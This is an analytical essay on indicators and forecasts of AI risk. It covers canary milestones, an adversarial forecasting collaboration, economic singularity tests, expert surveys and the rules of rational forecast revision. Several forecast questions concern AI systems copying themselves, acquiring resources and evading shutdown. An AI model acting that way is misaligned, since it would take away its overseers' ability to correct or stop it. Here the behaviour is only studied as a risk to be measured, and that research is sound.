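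Their method begins with an event of concern. Experts from several fields list the milestones AI would have to pass before it. Organisers should ask them about what they know first-hand, such as the limits of the methods they use every day, and then turn each limit into a milestone. Next, the experts draw a causal map in which an arrow from A to B means progress on A allows further progress on B. The canaries are the milestones that many others depend on, and any bottleneck that blocks the only route to an important later milestone.

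Cremer and Whittlestone illustrated this with the use of language models to manipulate voters. Organisers would first interview people who run online political campaigns about what limits their influence. The campaigners might answer that voters stop chatting once they notice they are talking to a bot. Machine learning specialists, developmental linguists and evolutionary biologists would then map the language skills that a convincing bot needs. One canary in this example is sentiment analysis, in which software detects the feeling expressed in a text. Regulators could monitor research on it or restrict access to that research.

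No panel produced this result, since the two researchers wrote the illustration themselves. They also drew the map for their second example, although its milestones came from interviews with 25 experts. The event in that case was AI that matches an average adult on the cognitive skills needed for economically relevant tasks. They tentatively suggested three canaries:

- representing concepts as separate parts that the system can recombine, which they thought would support grammar, mathematical reasoning and flexible memory
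- flexible memory, meaning the ability to store knowledge, reuse it and revise it as new information arrives
- reasoning about things that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention

Sentiment analysis would have given no useful warning to anyone who adopted it as a canary in 2021, because companies were already selling software for it when the chapter appeared. Chatbots can now hold long conversations on almost any subject, so the bottleneck behind sentiment analysis has largely gone. General-purpose language models also gained many language skills from the same training at roughly the same time, which left little time to act between milestones.

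The other three canaries are harder to check. AI systems have recently produced proofs that solve major mathematical problems, and the map places mathematical reasoning after recombinable concepts. Either AI systems have passed the recombinable concepts canary, or the map was wrong to treat it as a requirement. If they have passed it, nobody can say when. A canary can't serve as a warning if experts can only infer it from the abilities that came after it. It is even less clear whether AI systems have flexible memory. Many can save notes and consult them later, but most don't go on learning from their work after training.

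More visible milestones avoid some of this trouble. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* summarises an article that proposed three: AI that formulates its own learning problems, fully autonomous driving, and conversation systems that can answer complex queries. AI has clearly reached the third. Driverless taxis carry passengers in some cities but cannot yet drive everywhere. An analyst using this list would have needed to decide beforehand whether to raise the alarm after one milestone or only after all three.

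Cremer and Whittlestone anticipated some of these problems. They acknowledged that their approach assumes a delay between milestones, and that passing a canary could sometimes lead to very rapid progress. They also expected researchers to add milestones and arrows as they learned more, which could change which milestones count as canaries. They argued that the realistic alternative is for individuals to make their own ad hoc guesses, which they expected to be wrong more often.

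That may well be true, but only a trial with dated copies of each map could show it. Without them, the experts could redraw the arrows after a surprise, and the final map would appear to have predicted the surprise.

### Asking opponents what would change their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, asked people who disagreed about AI risk which events would change their minds, rather than which milestones lead to others. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, which ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023.

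The researchers recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, and the other two were domain experts. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

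The sceptics and the concerned participants disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. At the start, the median sceptic put the probability at 0.10% and the median concerned participant put it at 25%.

Participants read background material, argued on an online forum and held video calls every two weeks with someone from the other side. On these calls, each person summarised the other's view, then the pair looked for events by 2030 that might change their forecasts. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions that took ten minutes each to forecast and four that took about an hour each. For each question, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and how likely they would consider a catastrophe if the answer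 turned out to be "yes".

Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions by how much each forecaster could expect to learn from the answer. If C is the event in the question, this value of information is

VOI = P(C) × D(if C happens) + P(not C) × D(if C does not happen)

D = p × log(p / q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

Here, q is the forecaster's current probability of catastrophe and p is the probability after learning the answer. Logarithms are base 10. D is zero when the answer leaves the probability unchanged, and it grows as p moves away from q.

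In their example, Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She sees a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she will raise her forecast to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. D is about 0.0080 in the first case and 0.0027 in the second. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, these give the question a value of 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would have a value of 0.217, so the question has about 2% of the maximum value. The concerned group's best questions were about as informative.

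The average of Alice's two possible future forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, is 20%, the same as her present forecast. If the average were different, she should already have changed her forecast. For the same reason, a sceptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%.

The table gives median answers to five of the questions, with the concerned group first in each cell.

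| Event by 2030 | Probability of "yes" | Forecast of catastrophe if "yes" | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 1.35% / 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 0.43% / 1.15% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.10% | 2.43% / 0% |
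| AI solves one of a set of famous mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% | 0.29% / 0% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.10% | 0% / 0% |

The question about testers referred to METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. A "yes" would multiply the median sceptic's forecast by ten, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 10. That makes it a strong indicator, but the sceptics expect to learn little from it because they think a "yes" is very unlikely. Rosenberg and colleagues call events like this "red flags" and list them separately. An analyst who ranks indicators only by expected learning could drop the events that would change forecasts most if they occurred.

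This was also the best question for reducing disagreement. In one typical pair, Blake, a sceptic, put the probability of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, from the concerned group, put it at 22.9%. If the testers found these abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would hardly change, so the gap would widen. If they found nothing by 2030, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4%. Across both outcomes, the researchers expected the gap to shrink by about one percentage point, or 5%. Most of that reduction would come from years in which the testers found nothing, which count as evidence only if someone keeps running the tests.

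The discussions themselves had little effect on the forecasts. After eight weeks, the median was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the concerned participants. Six concerned participants had lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had responded to AI risk that spring. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so lack of understanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. The sceptics had also spent a median of 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the concerned group.

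For both superforecasters and safety researchers, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This is a problem for anyone building a warning system, because such questions track opinion within each group, and someone still has to observe the AI systems directly.

A question's value also depended heavily on its wording. Both groups cared whether AI systems would tend to seek resources and avoid shutdown whatever their goals, but a question about four peer-reviewed demonstrations of this had no value for the median participant in either group. One participant thought such demonstrations would be too easy to produce, and another asked who would judge them.

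With 11 people in each group, most of the rankings are uncertain, and only a few questions kept their places when the researchers resampled the participants. The researchers didn't ask how people would react if several events happened together, so the effects of individual events can't simply be added up. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented on the institute's summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024), that he thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. An indicator that is of little use for predicting extinction may still help predict that broader set of outcomes.

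### A question that has probably resolved

Most of the questions run until 2030 and can't be answered "no" before then, but the mathematical question has almost certainly been answered already. It asked whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, any of Hilbert's unsolved problems, or any of the Millennium Prize problems.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Millennium Prize problem about the equations that describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the proof shows the equations can "blow up", or break down. The work took 88 hours and 10,000 AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026).

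Mathematicians have since found problems with the proof. OpenAI had supplied a version in computer code, which software can check for logical errors. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that this code doesn't match the written paper (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*). Hansen still thinks the code contains a real solution.

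Other results strengthen the case for a "yes". In November, researchers announced an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is both a Millennium problem and one of Hilbert's problems. Specialists in computer-checked mathematics have certified the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. A committee of five physicists also accepted an OpenAI proof of the first half of another Millennium problem. The second half remains open, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, so that result would not count on its own. Formally, the answer depends on whether a panel of experts decides that AI supplied the key pieces of a solution.

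In 2023, the sceptics gave this event a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%. It surprised both groups, but neither had expected it to change their forecasts of catastrophe much. The median sceptic's forecast was 0.12% if the event happened and 0.10% if it did not. The corresponding figures for the concerned group were 20% and 23.75%, so they expected to be slightly less worried if it happened. A surprising event can be a poor indicator if it is about as likely whether or not the risk is real.

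The written answers from 2023 make it harder to claim now that an AI solving a Millennium problem had always been an obvious warning sign. The participants may have good reasons to think differently today, but they would have to explain what they have learned since. One reason could be timing, because the question treated a solution in 2026 the same as one in December 2029, although the earlier date suggests faster progress. A better question would have asked for a separate forecast of catastrophe for each year a solution might come.

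### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Economists can test for rapid change with statistics that governments already publish. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) asked whether the economy was nearing a point, which he called the Singularity, when computing and AI would sharply accelerate growth. He built a model to work out in advance what that point would look like.

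*Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post about the paper, gives the assumptions behind a typical run. The amount of labour stays constant, and technology makes capital (machines, buildings and software) 10% more effective each year. Firms can replace labour with information capital, such as computers and software, easily enough that capital's share of income rises as capital improves.

Improvements in capital add roughly 10% times capital's share of income to annual growth, leaving aside any increase in the amount of capital. That is 3.5 percentage points when the share is 35% and 7 when it is 70%. Growth therefore accelerates as capital's share rises, even though the pace of innovation never changes, and the early signs should appear in several statistics at once.

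Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy* went through the 2015 results, and the main tests came out as follows.

| What should happen as a singularity approaches | What US data showed in 2015 |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | No |
| Investment goods get cheaper relative to wages at an accelerating rate | No |
| The stock of capital rises rapidly relative to output | No |
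| Capital's share of national income rises | Yes, modestly |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Yes |

*Failed Singularity Model* counts six predictions and Futurism counts seven, but on either count only two pointed towards a singularity. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

He published a revised version as Nordhaus (2021). The forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* reports that productivity growth was slowing by then, and interprets his tests as showing no singularity before 2100. Capital's share of income should approach 100% as a singularity gets closer, but American workers still receive more than half of national income. Both versions came out before firms began using large language models widely, so the tests need to be repeated on newer data before they can support conclusions about today's AI.

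Naming several tests and publishing the failures alongside the successes is a strength, because someone who wanted to argue that a singularity was coming could otherwise have pointed to capital's rising share of income alone. That share can also rise because large firms gain market power or unions weaken, so its likelihood ratio is probably low.

The negative results are also weaker evidence than they look. New technologies often take years to affect productivity, so growth would probably have been slow in 2015 and 2021 whether an acceleration was 20 years away or never coming. One commenter on the forum post accepted the tests as evidence against an early singularity and thought that economic arguments alone would put the chance of one by 2100 below 50%, but would still have kept a meaningful probability on one arriving soon.

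These indicators probably move too late to warn of danger. Criminals could use a model to break into a hospital's computer systems before it raises national productivity. The participants in the adversarial collaboration also saw little connection between near-term growth and catastrophe, which is why the growth question in the earlier table has no value for the median person on either side.

### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

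Changes in particular jobs can show up in employment records long before they appear in national productivity. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen follow American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations where AI can do the most. In their August 2026 update, employment in this group was 19% below that of its peers, compared with 13% in their first version a year earlier. They found no widespread displacement of workers.

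The first figure came from a search through payroll data for effects of AI, so it warrants some of the caution that applies to any pattern noticed after the event. The update is a fairer test because the economists had already named the group and the direction of the change. If AI was reducing the hiring of beginners, they should have seen a wider gap a year later, provided they measured it the same way both times.

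Remote work is a rival explanation. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI are computer jobs that people can do from home. New employees learn partly by sitting near experienced colleagues, so a firm whose staff work remotely may find beginners harder to train and hire fewer of them, regardless of what AI can do. Experienced workers would be less affected, the same pattern AI might produce.

In a hypothetical example, an analyst starts with a 30% probability that AI is the main cause. If a gap this large had an 80% chance of appearing if AI was the main cause and a 40% chance otherwise, the likelihood ratio would be 2, and seeing the gap would raise the probability to only 46%. A large and growing gap can therefore leave its cause uncertain.

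In the 2025 version, the economists excluded occupations suited to remote work and still found a decline, which is evidence against remote work as the whole explanation. The gap among young people in exposed on-site jobs would therefore be a sharper indicator than the overall figure. Comparing them with young people in remote jobs that AI can hardly do would help, but few such jobs exist because AI can do at least part of most work that people can do entirely on a computer.

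## What a series of revised forecasts can show

Forecasters combine many indicators and other knowledge into a single probability or date. When they repeat the same forecast every few months, their revisions can show a signal growing stronger or weaker. But a forecast date can also move when nobody has learned anything, and a survey's result can move because different people answered. To interpret the revisions, an analyst first needs to know how a good forecast should behave.

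### Why the average revision should be zero

Suppose a forecaster gives probability p to a fixed event, such as an AI-assisted attack closing a major hospital by the end of 2030. Over the next year she will see some new evidence, e, which could take many forms. Her present probability is already an average over those forms, weighted by how likely each one is:

p = Σ P(e) × P(event given e) = E[next year's p]

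E[next year's p − p] = 0

The first line holds because P(event given e) is the probability she will assign to the event next year if she sees e. The second follows by subtraction. This is why, in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the average of Alice's two possible future forecasts equalled her present one.

The rule concerns the average revision, which can differ from the most likely one. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023) gives the example of someone who thinks a French president has a 60% chance of re-election. She should expect the next piece of news to be good for him, because good news is more common when a candidate is going to win. Good news might move her forecast to 63% and bad news to 54%. If good news is twice as likely as bad, her average forecast after the news is still 60%, even though she will probably revise upwards.

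Forecasts on questions with a deadline are lopsided in a similar way. If the hospital attack could happen at any time, each month without one leaves less time for it to happen before the deadline. The forecaster should usually lower her probability slightly each month, and raise it to 100% in the rare month when the attack occurs. A slow decline is therefore normal, and a flat line can be a warning. If her forecast stays at 20% as the deadline approaches, she must have come to think an attack in any given month is more likely.

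### Forecasts that move too little or too much

Economists have turned the rule into tests. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, called a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available when the forecaster makes it. He tested a weaker version, which considers only past forecasts and requires that revisions be uncorrelated with earlier revisions. If a forecaster who raises her estimate one quarter usually raises it again the next, she could have raised it further the first time.

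Nordhaus applied the test to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. Revisions were positively correlated in 50 of his 51 tests, which suggests that forecasters were responding to news too slowly.

The test needs many revisions. A survey with four rounds provides three revisions, which give only two pairs of consecutive revisions to correlate. Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, showed how to get more from short series by pooling forecasts of different events. An analyst studying AI forecasts would therefore learn more from fifty questions with a few revisions each than from one famous forecast.

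Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a test for probabilities. They compare how much a forecaster changes her mind with how much more certain she becomes:

movement = Σ (p at the next date − p at this date)²

uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. If p is the present forecast and q is the next one, the movement in that step minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2p − 1)(p − q). The average value of q is p, so this difference averages zero.

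Say a forecaster puts the chance that two fair coin tosses both land heads at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, her forecast drops to 0%, a movement (squared change) of 0.0625. If it lands heads, her forecast rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100% after the second toss, a total movement of 0.3125. The average of the two cases is 0.1875, which equals her starting uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75.

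Suppose a forecaster's probability rises from 50% to 100% in five steps of 10 percentage points. Each step adds 0.1², or 0.01, so total movement is 0.05. Her uncertainty falls from 0.25 to zero with only a fifth of the movement that a rational forecaster would show on average. If she did this on many questions, she would probably be under-reacting to new evidence or giving her earlier opinion too much weight.

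Augenblick and Rabin calculate that 200 independent forecast streams starting at 50% and ending at 0% or 100% should have a total movement between 14.6 and 85.4 at least 95% of the time. Two hundred streams that each moved as little as this one would total only 10, below that range. Twenty would be too few to detect the shortfall with this version of the test, which makes worst-case assumptions.

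A single series of forecasts can't prove that a forecaster is updating irrationally. In a case adapted from one of their examples, a politician will win unless she makes a gaffe in one of five debates. The chance of a gaffe is 1 in 6 in the first debate, then 1 in 7, 1 in 8, 1 in 9 and 1 in 10. Her chance of getting through all five is 50%, and the correct forecast rises by ten points after each clean debate. A rational forecaster will therefore produce this suspicious-looking steady rise half the time. In the other half, the forecast falls to zero when she makes a gaffe, and those large falls bring the average movement up to 0.25.

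This is a serious limit for anyone following one forecast of AI catastrophe. Such a forecast is a single stream, and it hasn't resolved.

Forecasters err in both directions. Augenblick and Rabin examined more than 3,000 people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014 and found that the forecasts moved 20% more than the gain in certainty justified. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) may help explain why this differs from Nordhaus's result. It reports that people over-react to signals carrying little information and under-react to signals carrying a lot, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. An analyst who collects faint signs of AI risk may therefore revise a forecast too far in response to each one, and then not far enough when strong evidence arrives.

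Small changes deserve little attention. A forecaster who starts at 50% and always moves by one percentage point would need 2,500 moves, on average, to reach certainty, because each adds only 0.0001 to total movement. Real forecasts needn't move so evenly. A commenter on the forum post *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* imagined someone who spreads a 50% probability of AI doom evenly over the next ten years. Her forecast would change by about a tenth of a point in a typical week, and by more than a point only if disaster struck.

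### Why a median arrival date drifts later

Many AI forecasters publish a median arrival date instead of a probability, and the zero-average rule doesn't apply to medians. Suppose a forecaster thinks a capability has a 10% chance of arriving in 2027 and, if it still hasn't arrived, a 10% chance in each later year. Her median is 2033, the first year by which arrival is more likely than not. If 2027 passes without it, the same odds apply from 2028 onwards, and her median becomes 2034.

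There is a 90% chance of that. Otherwise, the capability arrives and the date is 2027. Weighted by probability, the possible medians average 2033.3, so she should expect her median to move later. Her mean date does follow the rule. It is 2036 now, with a 90% chance of becoming 2037 and a 10% chance of becoming 2027, which averages 2036.

The drift can be larger. The forecaster discussed earlier gave a capability a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2032 and 80% by the end of 2045. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2028 and she has learned nothing else, her new median is the date by which she originally gave it a 55% chance. Assuming she spread her probability evenly between the end of 2032 and the end of 2045, that date is in early 2035, more than two years after her original median.

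If a forecaster's median date for a capability stays the same as the years pass, that implies the forecaster has found reasons to expect the capability sooner. A median date that moves about a year later each year may reflect no new evidence.

An analyst cannot tell from a list of predicted dates alone whether a forecaster is revising sensibly. Augenblick and Rabin show that any sequence of expected values could come from a rational person, because the right size of revision depends on how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Jumping back and forth by two years is erratic if the possible dates span five years but unremarkable if they span a century. Forecasters who want others to check their revisions should publish the whole probability distribution.

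### Carlsmith on worry that people can see coming

In his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the zero-average rule to how worried people are about AI. Many people find the risk abstract but expect they would take it much more seriously with highly capable AI systems in front of them. Carlsmith argued that people who can foresee that reaction, and think it would be reasonable, should worry more now. He wrote that his own considered view had already anticipated such systems, but his gut reaction caught up only when he saw them.

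The zero-average rule limits how large a rise a person can foresee. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 3% can't consistently believe there is an even chance that their estimate will be 20% in five years.

She can still expect to reach 20% if AI progress is very fast. If she gives very fast progress a 10% chance, she must expect to fall to about 1% if progress is slower. A person can therefore accept Carlsmith's argument and think she will probably become less worried.

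The argument also depends on the future reaction being reasonable. A fluent machine might frighten people without revealing much about the danger, and someone who expects to overreact has no reason to raise her estimate in advance. I think the best use of the argument is to ask forecasters what they would have to see to double their estimates, and how likely they are to see it.

### What moved the AI Impacts surveys

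The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports the year by which respondents as a group gave such machines a 50% chance of existing.

| Survey round | 50% date | Years away |
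|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024, published September 2026 | 2042 | 18 |

The forecast date moved 19 years earlier over eight years in which no machines of this kind appeared. The passage of time alone should, if anything, have moved it later, so something else caused the change.

A change of wording is an unlikely explanation. The organisers kept almost all the questions identical in 2016, 2022 and 2023, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Other researchers ran a follow-up in 2019 but changed the definition of high-level machine intelligence, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns against comparing much of their data with results from the other surveys.

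A change in who responded is a stronger possibility. Each round samples people who have recently published, so the table doesn't show the same people revising their forecasts. In 2016 and 2022 the organisers invited authors from two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023, the round with the largest drop, they widened the pool to six venues. ChatGPT and GPT-4 also came out between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. An analyst could separate the effect of the new models from that of the wider pool by recalculating the 2023 date for NeurIPS and ICML authors alone.

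For the latest round, the organisers sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. They think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues the survey draws from. If these researchers expect faster progress than academics do, the survey will increasingly miss the people with the shortest forecasts.

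The way analysts process survey answers also affects the resulting forecast. Respondents give several pairs of years and probabilities, and *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts must fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Both steps involve judgement, so analysts comparing two rounds should run the same procedure on the raw answers from each.

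The largest difference between forecasts comes from how the organisers ask the question. In the latest round, the 50% date for automating every occupation was 2098, 56 years after the date for machines that can do every task. That gap is about three times the task date's total shift since 2016. The occupation date has also moved earlier, from 2116 in the 2023 round. Because the answers to two different questions have moved in the same direction, researchers' opinions have probably changed, although neither date is very reliable on its own.

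The median probability of extinction or similarly severe and permanent human disempowerment doubled from 5% to 10% between the last two rounds, but opinion probably changed less than this suggests. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the median only just reached that popular round number. A small change in how many people chose 10% over 5% could have caused most of the increase.

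Readers got the survey's answers 21 months after respondents gave them, so as an early warning it misses almost everything that happened in AI in 2025 and 2026.

### Metaculus and its swings

On the forecasting website Metaculus, people can revise their forecasts whenever they like, so delay is less of a problem. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit that covers AI, followed the site's forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI with human-level abilities across many kinds of task, would arrive. The forecast moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 a year later.

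80,000 Hours attributes this 28-month delay to disappointing evidence. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had improved quickly at mathematics and coding. Many people hoped the gains would spread to tasks such as booking a flight, but by late 2025 they had not. More than two-thirds of the improvement also seemed to come from giving models more time to think, and companies couldn't keep increasing that time at the same rate.

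The passage of time alone could account for part of the delay. If forecasters saw a constant yearly chance of AGI, a year without it would have moved their median twelve months later, leaving sixteen months for the evidence to explain.

In February 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI had released major new models on the same day, 80,000 Hours reported that experts were shortening their timelines again. By 26 July 2026, the Metaculus forecast was October 2032. Over the whole period of nearly nineteen months, the forecast date had moved fifteen months later. A forecaster who assumed a constant yearly chance and ignored all the news would have arrived at nearly the same date.

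80,000 Hours suspects that sentiment overshot in both directions. That is plausible given how people tend to treat weak signals, but the dates alone aren't enough to confirm it. The group of forecasters also changes as people join and leave, so an analyst who wants to isolate the effect of new evidence should track the people who forecast throughout.

### LEAP and forecasts of catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) questions a standing panel in repeated waves, which reduces the problem of changing respondents. However, the waves cover different subjects, with recent ones on robotics, the economy, security, AI research and timelines, so they provide a series of revised forecasts only where the institute repeats a question.

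The ninth wave, held between 19 May and 10 June 2026, was about serious harm. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios: a slow one, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both intellectual and physical work.

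| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A later revision would be much easier to interpret if experts gave separate answers for each scenario. Suppose an expert considers only these two scenarios, and her forecasts to 2100 match the medians, 10% with rapid progress and 2% with slower progress. If she gives rapid progress a 25% chance, her overall probability of catastrophe is 4%. It would rise to 6% if she later gave rapid progress a 50% chance, even though she hadn't changed her mind about how dangerous AI is at either pace. It would also rise to 6% if she kept the 25% and raised her forecast for the rapid scenario from 10% to 18%. Without her answers for each scenario, readers couldn't tell which change she had made.

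The same wave shows how much can depend on resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether an event has occurred. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models. If a later panel gives a higher probability, the order may well be the reason. But if the institute loosened the question to include such orders, the two forecasts would no longer be comparable.

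### How accurate the forecasts have been

Most questions about AI catastrophe won't resolve for years, but many forecasts of AI progress can already be checked. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours and sits on the LEAP panel, compared a range of them with events up to October 2026. The results below are from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

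| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test | Todd, well above the average: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
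| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium problems | Median AI researcher, December 2024: about 2054 | Apparently in September 2026 |
| GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

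Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what these leaders predicted would happen within six months took six to eighteen months.

Todd is arguing for a position, since he published an essay in March 2025 on why AGI might arrive by 2030, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. But he also reports his failures, including the 7% chance he gave AI of solving such a mathematical problem by the end of 2027. An older analysis published by Open Philanthropy found a similar pattern on Metaculus, where forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated other measures, including computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

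Some groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the forecasts examined in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* were mostly close. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where forecasters were 20 points too low. This group expected FrontierMath scores in 2025 that most of the LEAP panel did not expect by the end of 2026. Replacing one panel with another could therefore move a forecast by more than a year without any new evidence.

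*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that about a quarter of LEAP's experts in 2025 gave AI a chance of 81% or more of solving a Millennium problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less. An analyst who follows only the median would not notice if these two groups moved in opposite directions.

Forecasts that repeatedly underestimate progress look like the under-reaction that Nordhaus found. Todd's explanation fits this, at least for his own forecasts. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he often set his numbers halfway between the older trend and the faster one, but the faster trend continued. However, several of the questions in the table depended on whether it would continue, so the misses are closer to one large miss than to six independent ones.

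Forecasters predicted GDP and employment well, so they were not too cautious about everything. A surprise on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence of an immediate surprise in the economy. The errors in the benchmark forecasts are more worrying for harms that need only a capable model and a motivated user, because a warning based on those forecasts would have come too late.

### Whether extinction probabilities can guide policy

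The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects can be useful. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, from AI as Normal Technology, they reject forecasts of human extinction as a basis for policy.

They argue that a forecaster needs some way to justify a probability to a sceptic. Insurers can point to past accidents involving similar drivers. Astronomers can combine records of thousands of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate the chance of a huge one. Human extinction caused by AI has no comparable past cases and no reliable theory, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, an AI expert at the 75th percentile put the chance of such an extinction by 2100 at 12%, at least a hundred times the estimate of a superforecaster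 at the 25th percentile.

A forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million could still have an excellent record overall, because ordinary scoring hardly penalises overestimates of very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of everything and another who is identical except that she never goes below 1%. Telling them apart reliably on a wide mix of questions would take around a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule and a trillion with another.

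They add that people who already worry about AI are more likely to become AI safety researchers or forecasters, which could raise risk estimates. They want policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, because restrictions on AI would be costly and governments owe the people affected a justification.

One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claims that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase it. Policies should then also work tolerably well if the risk is high. I find this persuasive against their confidence about restrictions, though it doesn't make the probabilities more reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom, so the disagreement is partly about political values.

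Another reader thought the problem was more fundamental, because a forecast about AI cannot exclude human effort. An asteroid forecast can leave out attempts to deflect the asteroid, but AI companies work on control and reliability as part of making a usable product. It is therefore unclear how much precaution forecasters assume when they give a probability of extinction.

Forecasters can partly avoid the scoring problem by predicting smaller disasters. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2031. Together, these imply about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031. Enough questions like this would produce a track record within a few years, although skill at predicting such events might not carry over to predicting extinction.

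Even a badly biased panel might detect a change in risk. If the same people overestimate a risk tenfold every year, a doubling of their median still reflects a doubling of the risk as they see it. But this works only while the bias stays constant. Narayanan and Kapoor also give a reason to doubt that the panel would revise its forecasts freely. With so little evidence, forecasters may start from the last published median and adjust it only slightly.

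## What a sensitivity analysis measures

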